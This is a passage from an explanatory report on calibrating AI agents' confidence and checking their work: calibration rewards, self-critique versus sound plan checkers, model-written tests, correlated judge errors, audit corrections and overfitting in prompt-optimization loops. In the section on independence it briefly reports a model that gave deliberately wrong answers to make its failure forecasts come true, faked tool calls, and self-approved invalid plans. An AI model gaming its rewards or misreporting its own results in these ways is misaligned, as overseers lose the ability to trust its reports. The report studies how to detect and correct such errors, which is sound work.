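Ma and colleagues dispute that a single reward can serve both aims in practice. In their tests, a model trained with RLCR solved 32.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% for one trained with the ordinary correctness reward. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the RLCR model scored 56.5%. The model trained with the ordinary reward scored 57.4% when it had to state its confidence and 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities instead. The RLCR model also scored lower on all three coding benchmarks, by 1.3 to 5.3 points.

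Their explanation is that if a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, a training step that makes correct answers more likely also raises its average confidence, which worsens its calibration. The two parts of the reward then conflict. Damani and colleagues' proof concerns the policy with the highest possible reward, so it doesn't rule out such a conflict during training.

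Ma and colleagues therefore rewarded the words of the solution only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. They scored the confidence partly against the model's success rate over eight attempts at the same problem, which is a less noisy target than one success or failure. Their method, DCPO, averaged 60.8% accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks with an ECE of 0.128, close to RLCR's 0.139, so its main advantage was in accuracy. Damani and colleagues had tried something similar, but only after a model had finished learning to answer, and got a poor AUROC of 0.53. Separate rewards may work better when the model learns both skills at once, although the experiments also differed in models and tasks.

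Training with a proper scoring rule can also fail because of the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, gives a model several attempts at the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models overconfident when they forecast uncertain outcomes.

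When most forecasts in a group are above 50%, their rewards differ more if the event doesn't happen than if it does, so the division shrinks the model's updates more when the event doesn't happen. Forecasts rise, the imbalance grows, and they rise further. In a simulation with known probabilities, the forecasts ended up at 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. For Qwen3-4B, trained to predict the results of gene experiments, removing the division lowered ECE from 0.292 to 0.036 and raised AUROC slightly, from 0.69 to 0.72. Damani and colleagues left the division out.

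Training can also stall if a model starts out giving nearly the same confidence every time. Reinforcement learning can only reward forecasts the model makes, and a model that nearly always forecasts 95% will rarely try 40%, even when 40% would receive a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a preliminary stage that trains the model to use a wider range of forecasts, with targets based on how often its own sampled answers are right. Across 16 benchmarks, adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination after reinforcement learning.

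Developers can also choose rewards that favor underconfidence or overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a range of such rewards, and models trained with them tended to err in the intended direction.

### Training an agent on the final outcome

RLCR trains a model's confidence in an answer it has just given. In October 2026, Hathidara published a method for training forecasts during longer tasks. At every step, the agent chooses an action and states the probability, *c*, that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, every forecast is scored against its outcome, *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward for each forecast is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². Judging individual steps would be harder, since a task can have many valid routes and a reasonable action can still be part of a failed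 attempt.

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld's household tasks, TextWorld's games and WebShop's simulated online shopping. The table gives the AUROC of the forecasts on other recorded runs.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| After training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Prediction from depth and length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
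| After training, with the effect of depth and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest forecasts were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt. The third row is a control that predicts success using only how many steps the agent has taken and how much text it has written, both of which a harness can easily count. Failed attempts often run longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. The control beat the trained forecasts in ALFWorld and TextWorld.

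The forecasts still contained information beyond depth and length. With the effect of those two removed, their AUROC stayed above 0.6 everywhere, while the untrained model's fell to between 0.48 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they are based on only about 20 successes.

The form of the reward made little difference to how well the forecasts ranked successes above failures. In WebShop, six forms produced AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882. One of them, the absolute difference, is not a proper scoring rule. But AUROC ignores the level of the forecasts, which is what an improper rule distorts, so this comparison doesn't show that the six are equally good.

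Hathidara then trained the agent while it worked on live ALFWorld tasks, with six attempts at each. The training used four variants of the Brier reward, each with a small extra term to keep the agent's forecasts from bunching together. The average forecast fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. A control version, rewarded only for completing tasks and stating its forecasts in the right format, did not improve. None of the training noticeably changed the agent's success rate, which stayed at about 20%.

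Most of the improvement in ECE came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts contribute more steps, so only about 5% of all steps came from successful ones. The trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, about the same as a constant forecast at the average success rate would have scored. In the first three steps, where successes and failures contribute more equally, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, a little better than a constant forecast's 0.15 to 0.16.

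The early forecasts also ranked steps better. Their AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. A step's position cannot explain this increase, since the step number alone scored 0.50 in that window. When Hathidara compared different tasks, the early AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task showed no detectable improvement, and none of the versions met the success criterion fixed in advance. These within-task comparisons covered only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest gain.

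The clearest change was in the agent's first forecast, made before the environment had responded to anything. Before training, this forecast was exactly 50% for all 64 tasks in one check. After training, its AUROC was between 0.642 and 0.700. The agent could not yet predict which attempts at a given task would succeed, but it had learned to recognize tasks it tends to fail. This is expected, because when all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers every forecast for that task.

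This is somewhat useful for deciding early which work to hand to a person. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, success rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it. But if the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early forecasts, it would have succeeded on about 35% of them both before and after training. Once the untrained agent had seen some feedback, its forecasts already sorted whole tasks about as well as the trained agent's did.

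In TextWorld, live training seemed to help the agent distinguish attempts at the same task in the first few steps. The evidence is weak, because the trained agent's AUROC was 0.506 and the control version's was 0.517. In WebShop, the agent succeeded so rarely that live training gave no clear result. In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance.

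### Models, new tasks and the source of the labels

| Method | Models tested | Tested on new kinds of task? | Source of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Benchmark's software tests |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and four open models | Yes, with mixed results | Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing answers with a reference |
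| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Yes, with a remaining ECE of about 0.2 | Automatic checks in training; a small language model as judge for some tests |
| DCPO (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | No, only other mathematics and coding benchmarks | Automatic checks |
| Training on the final outcome (Hathidara) | Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters | No, only new tasks in the same environment | The simulated environments |

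None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026, and all the reinforcement learning was on small models. Larger models might have more knowledge of their own limits for training to bring out, or their initial confidence might be too uniform for training to improve much.

All the methods also depend on outcomes being recorded correctly. The reward 1 − (*c* − *Y*)² trains a model to state the probability that the record will show a success. The lenient checker in the earlier example recorded a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%. With a checker like that, an agent would get the highest average reward by saying 73%, so training would create the overconfidence it was supposed to remove. Platt scaling fitted to the same record would also produce overconfident forecasts.

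Even fairly accurate labels limit what the results can show. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample, so their method's ECE of 0.031 on HLE could be smaller than the error in the labels. Damani and colleagues found that mistakes by the automatic checker could destabilize training on mathematics, and kept only problems with numerical answers to make checking almost perfect. Few of the tasks people give to agents have answers that can be checked this reliably.

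## Independent verification and what it requires

Training and recalibration both depend on correctly recorded outcomes, and an agent is often wrong about whether it succeeded. Planning puzzles give the clearest measurements of how much an outside check helps, because a program can determine for certain whether a plan works.

### Self-critique and outside validation in planning

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in AI planning where a hand rearranges blocks into given stacks, one block at a time. A program called VAL checks a proposed plan by following its moves in order, testing whether the rules allow each move in the current position and whether the last move reaches the goal. Researchers call such a checker sound because it never accepts an invalid plan.

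*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) compared VAL with self-critique. GPT-4 proposed a plan and then judged it in a separate prompt. If it judged the plan invalid, it tried again, given its own criticism, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 puzzles in a single attempt, 55 with self-critique and 88 when VAL judged the plans.

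GPT-4 approved 92 of its 100 final plans, including 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Counting its approvals as successes would therefore give a success rate of 92%, when the real rate was 55%.

Many researchers expected self-critique to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this on four kinds of puzzle, again with GPT-4.

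| Puzzles solved | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker with feedback | Sound checker without feedback, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring (give linked points different colors) | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (Blocksworld with disguised names) | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

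Self-critique lowered the score on every puzzle except Blocksworld. Checking a coloring only requires comparing the colors at the two ends of each link, yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the last column, GPT-4 answered the same question repeatedly, without receiving any criticism, until the sound checker accepted an answer. Most of the gain therefore came from many guesses and a checker that reliably recognized a correct one.

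Repeated attempts also make a weak checker more dangerous. On a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans, GPT-4 accepted 64 of the 345 invalid ones (19%), whereas it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans (84%) in the earlier study. The two sets of plans differed in other ways, but retrying probably explains much of the gap, because the loop stops at the first plan that GPT-4 approves. If every invalid plan had an independent 19% chance of approval, an agent that never found a valid plan would still get one approved within 15 attempts about 95% of the time. A false-pass rate measured on single attempts can therefore be far too low for work that an agent resubmits until it passes.

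### Why later experiments found gains from self-critique

These GPT-4 results are out of date. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports much better results with an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks, the model solved 49.8% in one attempt, 85.5% with self-critique, and 89.3% when it critiqued each plan five times and took a majority vote. With VAL as the critic, it solved 91.5%, so self-critique provided nearly all of the available benefit.

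Much of the difference came from the instructions. Gemini received the formal rules of the puzzle and had to go through the plan one action at a time, looking up each action's preconditions, checking whether they held and writing down the resulting position. VAL follows essentially the same procedure. In tests on puzzles with three to seven blocks, Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the instructions.

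| Instructions for the critique | Solved at first attempt | Solved after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rules and a three-step procedure for each action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Procedure, but no formal rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a general request to evaluate the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Asking for self-critique in general terms barely helped, much as in the older experiments. Results also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller puzzles, while the much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

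The remaining errors were mostly false passes, and they mattered more on harder puzzles. On puzzles with three to seven blocks, the score reached 79.5% with self-critique and 92.7% with VAL. On a hard set of navigation puzzles, self-critique improved the score by about 4 points, while VAL improved it by about 13. Taking five votes raised the score on a set of Blocksworld puzzles from 79.7% to 84.6%, which suggests that some false passes were random slips.

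Self-critique therefore works best when someone can state the rules completely and the model applies them step by step, but a program can usually apply such rules too. Bohnet and colleagues argue that most useful planning tasks, such as arranging a trip, have no perfect validator. Self-critique would be useful for those tasks, but they tested it only on puzzles with formal rules. They also relied on VAL to measure their results, and newer work still depends on it. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), for example, describes a system that uses VAL to select which of a model's plans to train on.

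### Tests that an agent writes for its own code

Much of agents' work is software, which is usually checked with tests. If an agent writes its own tests, they may repeat its mistakes. A test consists of an input and an expected output, and *Coding Triangle* (2025) shows that most of the problem comes from the expected outputs. When models wrote both parts, their programs' pass rates were up to 40% higher than on the real tests. When the models supplied only random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, pass rates were at most 5% higher.

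Models also write tests that catch fewer faults when they have already seen the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each programming task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests. Tests that the models wrote after faulty code caught about 14% of these faults, while tests written before any code existed caught 25%. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

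A fresh copy of a model that sees only the original request is therefore a better tester than one that has just read the faulty program. It still missed three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to catch.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, tested what happens when the expected outputs come from a trusted source. They studied programs that worked on an old version of Python, Node.js or SQLite and had to keep giving the right results after an upgrade. Many of the upgrades changed a result without causing an error message. The old program, running on the old version, supplied the expected outputs. Separate hidden checks determined whether a repair was correct.

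Tests on typical inputs let through 41% of the possible wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note that described the change, reduced this to 6.5%, and only 1% of correct repairs failed. GPT-5.6-luna was given the release note and the stated requirements but none of the repairs, and wrote up to three inputs for each task. These let through 7.0% of the wrong repairs.

In the same study, tests written by the model that made the repair were no worse than tests written by a different model. The test writer's ability seemed to matter more than its independence, but this comparison covered only 21 tasks, and the researchers planned it after seeing their results. The set-up also provided much of the independence that a separate test writer would, because the models wrote their tests before making repairs and the old program supplied the outputs. A model's misunderstanding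 therefore had few ways to affect the test.

Better models may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to catch. When models wrote whole programs, the unusual input reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, but only from 71% to 48% for the stronger GPT-5.6-luna. The figures for GPT-5.6-luna are uncertain because it wrote few wrong programs. If the pattern holds, a false-pass rate measured on an older model will underestimate the rate for its successor.

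### How often different models share a mistake

Using another company's model as the checker is an easy way to seek independence, but it helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and other shared features. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would affect every model.

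Panels of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula that Arbuzov applies to evaluators with shared biases then gives the number of independent votes:

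$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. But people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the models' errors are reasonable minority readings.

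Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Voting among these models could not produce a right answer to those problems, though a model that can't solve a problem may still recognize a wrong solution to it.

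For two checkers, the chance that both accept the same failed work depends on their false-pass rates, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

$$P(\text{both accept}) = f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

One study tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, the average correlation between models was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. The table combines these correlations with invented false-pass rates.

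| Each checker's false-pass rate | Correlation of errors | Failed work that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 30% | 0.36 (same family) | 16.6% |
| 30% | 0.26 (different families) | 14.5% |
| 20% | 0.36 (same family) | 9.8% |

In this example, choosing checkers from different families helps by about 2 points, while choosing checkers that are a third less likely to accept failed work helps by about 7. The experiments also showed little benefit from mixing families. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second method of reading the models' judgments, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

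### Whether models favor their own output

A checker may also favor its own work, though the evidence is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no such favoritism in forecasts about machine-learning ideas. They cite earlier studies in which language models rated their own outputs higher than other models' outputs, and later work in which part of the effect disappeared once researchers controlled for the quality of the answers and of the judge. When Kaddour and colleagues had two models review each other's patches, only one preferred its own.

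A judge that makes the same errors as the model it grades can appear to favor that model. Kim and colleagues had one model judge others by using its own answers as the key. The judge counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A judge that graded itself this way would always score 100%, even if it had no preference for its own work.

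Favoritism and shared errors need different remedies. Hiding the name of the model that did the work may reduce favoritism, but it does nothing about shared errors. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, using questions with known answers.

### What independence consists of

Software engineers defined independent checking long before AI agents existed. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. It was written for human teams, but each kind of independence has a plausible equivalent for agents.

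| Kind of independence | What it means in IEEE 1012 | A possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and generally use their own tools | The checker works out what counts as success from the original request, before it sees the agent's work or report |
| Managerial | A separate organization chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings freely | The agent cannot choose which tasks get checked, change the tests or edit the results |
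| Financial | A separate organization controls the budget for checking | The agent cannot spend the checking budget on the task, and the checker gains nothing from a pass |

A separate copy of the same model, run by a different team, could have managerial and financial independence. But it would lack much of the technical independence that the standard expects from different people, because both copies had the same training.

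Checking an AI agent's work requires evidence from outside the agent's report. In the earlier case of the pull request that still showed conflicts, even a checker from another company would have missed the failure if it had read only the agent's summary.

The checker must also be unlikely to share the agent's errors. The experiments with self-written tests suggest that even a language model can meet this requirement in practice, either by writing its tests without seeing the agent's work or by taking the expected results from a trusted program or a person.

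Even a capable checker can be unreliable if it has a stake in the result. In the earlier experiment on training models to forecast, one model learned to give deliberately wrong answers because this made its forecasts of failure come true. A checker that is rewarded during training for approving work may similarly learn to approve failures.

Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the tests or the records. In the study of time forecasts, the researchers kept the timer outside the agent's sandbox for this reason. METR's discovery of faked tool calls shows that the risk is real. People can also change a test after seeing the results, so Chen and colleagues recorded digital fingerprints of their study design before testing any repairs, to make later changes detectable.

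A check can have some of these qualities and lack others. Hidden tests written by the same model are safe from tampering but can share its misunderstandings. VAL has all four qualities, but it checks a plan only against a written description of the puzzle, so a plan can pass and still fail in practice if the description is wrong.

### Correcting a self-reported success rate

When an independent check of every task is too expensive, an audit of a random sample can correct the agent's records. The earlier formula for apparent success can be turned around to give the true success rate:

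$$\text{true success rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false-pass rate}}{\text{true-pass rate} - \text{false-pass rate}}$$

In the earlier example, the agent's records show 73% success, and its checker accepts 97% of successful work and 60% of failed work. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.73 - 0.60}{0.97 - 0.60} = \frac{0.13}{0.37} = 0.35$$

Dividing by 0.37 also multiplies any error in the reported rate by about 2.7. If the 73% comes from 400 tasks, its margin of error is about 4 points at 95% confidence. The corrected rate then has a margin of about 12 points, even if both pass rates are known exactly. The multiplier is larger with a more lenient checker, and would be 7.3 for GPT-4's verdicts on its final Blocksworld plans.

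In practice, somebody has to estimate the pass rates too. Suppose an auditor does so with 100 other tasks of the same kind, of which 35 succeed and 65 fail. The uncertainty in the pass rates then raises the margin on the corrected rate to about 25 points. The audited tasks alone give a much better estimate of the success rate, 35% with a margin of about 9 points.

If the audited tasks are a random sample of the agent's work, it is therefore better to use the audit directly. The agent's reports can still add a little. The auditor can find what share of the reported successes are real (about 47% in this example) and what share of the reported failures are actually successes (about 4%). Applying these shares to all 400 reports gives

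$$0.73 \times 0.465 + 0.27 \times 0.039 = 0.35$$

The margin falls from about 9.3 points to 8.8. All 400 reports together narrow it only about as much as 13 more audited tasks would, because this checker's verdicts contain so little information. Kohli cites a more general limit that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025. When a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of known answers needed by more than half.

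The formula with the two pass rates is most useful when somebody has measured those rates on a large set of earlier tasks and new tasks have no audit. It works only if the rates stay the same. If the checker started accepting 70% of failures instead of 60%, the formula with the old rates would give a success rate of 53% when the true rate was 35%. Regular new audits would catch this error.

The sample also has to be random. If people audit only work that looks suspicious, they will overestimate how often the agent fails. They should include work the checker rejected and judge each task before they see the agent's verdict. Arbuzov points out that a shared bias makes two panels agree more, so comparing their verdicts is no substitute for this audit.

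### Who should forecast and who should score

Only the scorer of a forecast needs to be independent. A biased forecaster can still be useful, because accurate scoring will show how large the bias is. Insiders may also know things that outsiders don't.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

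The company leaders had a financial interest in optimism, but their forecasts were closer to the truth than those of disinterested outsiders. This doesn't show that insiders always forecast better, because the review covers a single period of fast progress, when anyone inclined to optimism would have done well. Todd also scored his own forecasts, which were too low. His self-scoring is less of a problem than an agent's would be, because other people can compare his published forecasts with what happened.

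The evidence that insiders know more is weaker for AI agents. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, other models' results in each academic subject predicted a model's results much better than its own forecasts did. The sensible approach is to collect forecasts from the agent, other models and past success rates, and rely on whichever source has the best record. That comparison is fair only if an independent check determines the outcomes.

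### Cost, missing tests and wrong checkers

Independent checking is expensive, and skilled people may need hours to audit a single task. But the precision of an audit depends mainly on how many tasks people check. At a success rate of 35%, auditing 100 tasks gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, whether the agent has done 1,000 tasks or 100,000. Auditing only 20 gives a margin of about 21 points, which would usually be enough to show that an average forecast of 73% is too high.

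Small random audits often miss rare disasters. If one task in 1,000 goes badly wrong, an audit of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. People therefore need to check every high-stakes action separately.

Much valuable work has no easy test. For example, nobody can run a program to find out whether a research strategy or business plan was good. Sometimes evaluators can wait for the result or have experts judge a sample. Checking for contradictions can also reveal some errors when the correct answer is unknown. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them.

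This method gives only a minimum number of errors. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of those, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so there is no contradiction to reveal the error.

If no reliable check exists, the records should show the outcome as unknown. If 40 of 100 tasks are confirmed successes, 30 are confirmed failures and 30 are unknown, the success rate is between 40% and 70%. Using the agent's own reports of success for the unknown tasks would give a more precise figure, but people would have no good reason to believe it.

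Independent checkers can also be wrong. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests written by four language models and found that 19.7% failed to run properly. The rest mostly used normal inputs, as tests written by people also tend to do. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models were given a description of the correct behavior and inputs that would trigger the faults.

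Benchmarks have this weakness too. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the tests in SWE-bench often accept patches that don't solve the problem. If the same is true of the benchmarks in the coding experiments described earlier, the agents succeeded less often than reported and were even more overconfident. Tests that are too strict would have the opposite effect.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-luna review their hidden checks for all 73 tasks. It objected to the checks for 34 of them, most often because they seemed stricter than the task required. Three people then examined a sample of 40 for strictness. They rejected all 11 of the AI's strictness objections in the sample, but a majority found the checks for one task too strict. One of the three was the paper's first author, who already knew the results, so this review was not fully independent either. The researchers therefore scored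 the repairs again without the disputed checks, and none of the verdicts changed.

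## Held-out evaluation and what it requires

Even when an independent check scores every task correctly, an agent's results can overstate its performance if the same tasks are used both to choose a version of the agent and to measure it. The selection set is the group of tasks whose scores decide which plan, prompt or change to keep. A held-out set is used only for the final measurement, never for training, selection or adjustment. Because of the optimizer's curse, the winner's score on the selection set tends to be too high. Several experiments in 2026 measured the size of this error.

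### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

In October 2026, Hu and Tang tested small Qwen models that followed a short written instruction and tried to improve it. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote up to four new versions. The best new version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set. All 20 rounds used the same selection set. Hu and Tang then compared the final instruction's score on that set with its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

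The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). The main study was preregistered, with eight runs per condition. All figures below are in percentage points.

| | Real gain, 16 selection items | Real gain, 256 selection items | Selection score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Selection score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
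|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7-billion-parameter model | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5-billion-parameter model | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. The improvement was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. The loop's log was misleading on Banking77 with 16 items, where the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

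The loops had few good changes to find after the first round. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every proposed rewrite on held-out items. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the rewrites made little difference.

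A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from an instruction that was already good. In the four runs planned for each condition, loops with 16 selection items reported average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

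### Stricter rules for accepting changes

One possible remedy is to require stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried a significance test, a rule that chose a winner on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half, and a rule that shrank measured gains using data from pilot runs. With 16 items, none produced better final instructions overall than keeping whichever instructions scored higher. The shrinkage rule ended 2.1 points behind on average and the confirmation rule 1.6, though either difference could be due to chance.

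The significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, compared with 69 for the simple rule. It therefore missed 7 points of real gain on TREC for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. Many first rewrites were real improvements, but 16 items were too few for the test to confirm them. In later rounds, the simple rule may already have been fairly strict because the current instruction's score was itself lucky.

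*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports better results for a different test. It compares the old and new versions on the same items and ignores items that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the new version for each remaining item, so the stake grows by half when the new version is right and halves when it is wrong. PACE accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6.

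ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models, so that removing it would greatly improve accuracy. The simple rule accepted several changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate test items. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. In another test, with no large improvement to find, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them were not improvements. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang's preregistered runs showed no significant decline of this kind.

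The planted improvement was worth 57 points for one model and 74 for another, so a strict test could easily detect it. When ZayxShawn used a milder handicap worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them. Smaller gains are harder to prove, which may be why strict rules did worse in Hu and Tang's loops. Hu and Tang did not test PACE in their preregistered runs, but they note that a 16-item selection set rarely provides the wins PACE needs.

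PACE's 5% limit on the chance of accepting a useless candidate applies to each candidate separately. If 20 useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting at least one would be 64%. The limit is also no longer guaranteed if developers pick the best of several candidates before the test or reuse the same items in every round. A strict rule can prevent many pointless changes, but measuring the overall gain still requires tasks that weren't used to choose the changes.

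### What 64 unseen items can measure

Hu and Tang tested a form of held-out evaluation. They scored both the starting instruction and the instruction reached after 19 rounds, each on the same 64 items that the loop had never used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to compare candidates.

For those loops, the gain measured on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average. Measuring on the 64 new items removed this bias and reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a single measurement often could not show whether a loop had improved at all. The researchers estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

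A small audit on unseen items can be less accurate than a large selection set. For loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own estimate had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for an audit with 64 new items. The loop's estimate was biased by 1.8 points but had much less random error. Averaged over many loops, the small audit would be the better guide, because averaging cancels out random error but not bias.

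### The best of many prompts

Automatic prompt optimizers have the same problem. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, which rewrites a program's instructions and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. With 16 validation items, the scores GEPA used for selection implied gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. This does not mean that GEPA's published gains are wrong, because its developers measured those on separate test sets.

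Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a reporting method called SIREN. It takes the final shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. It uses one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure the result, then averages the results over the splits. This average estimates how well this way of choosing prompts performs on new questions, which can differ from the winning prompt's score.

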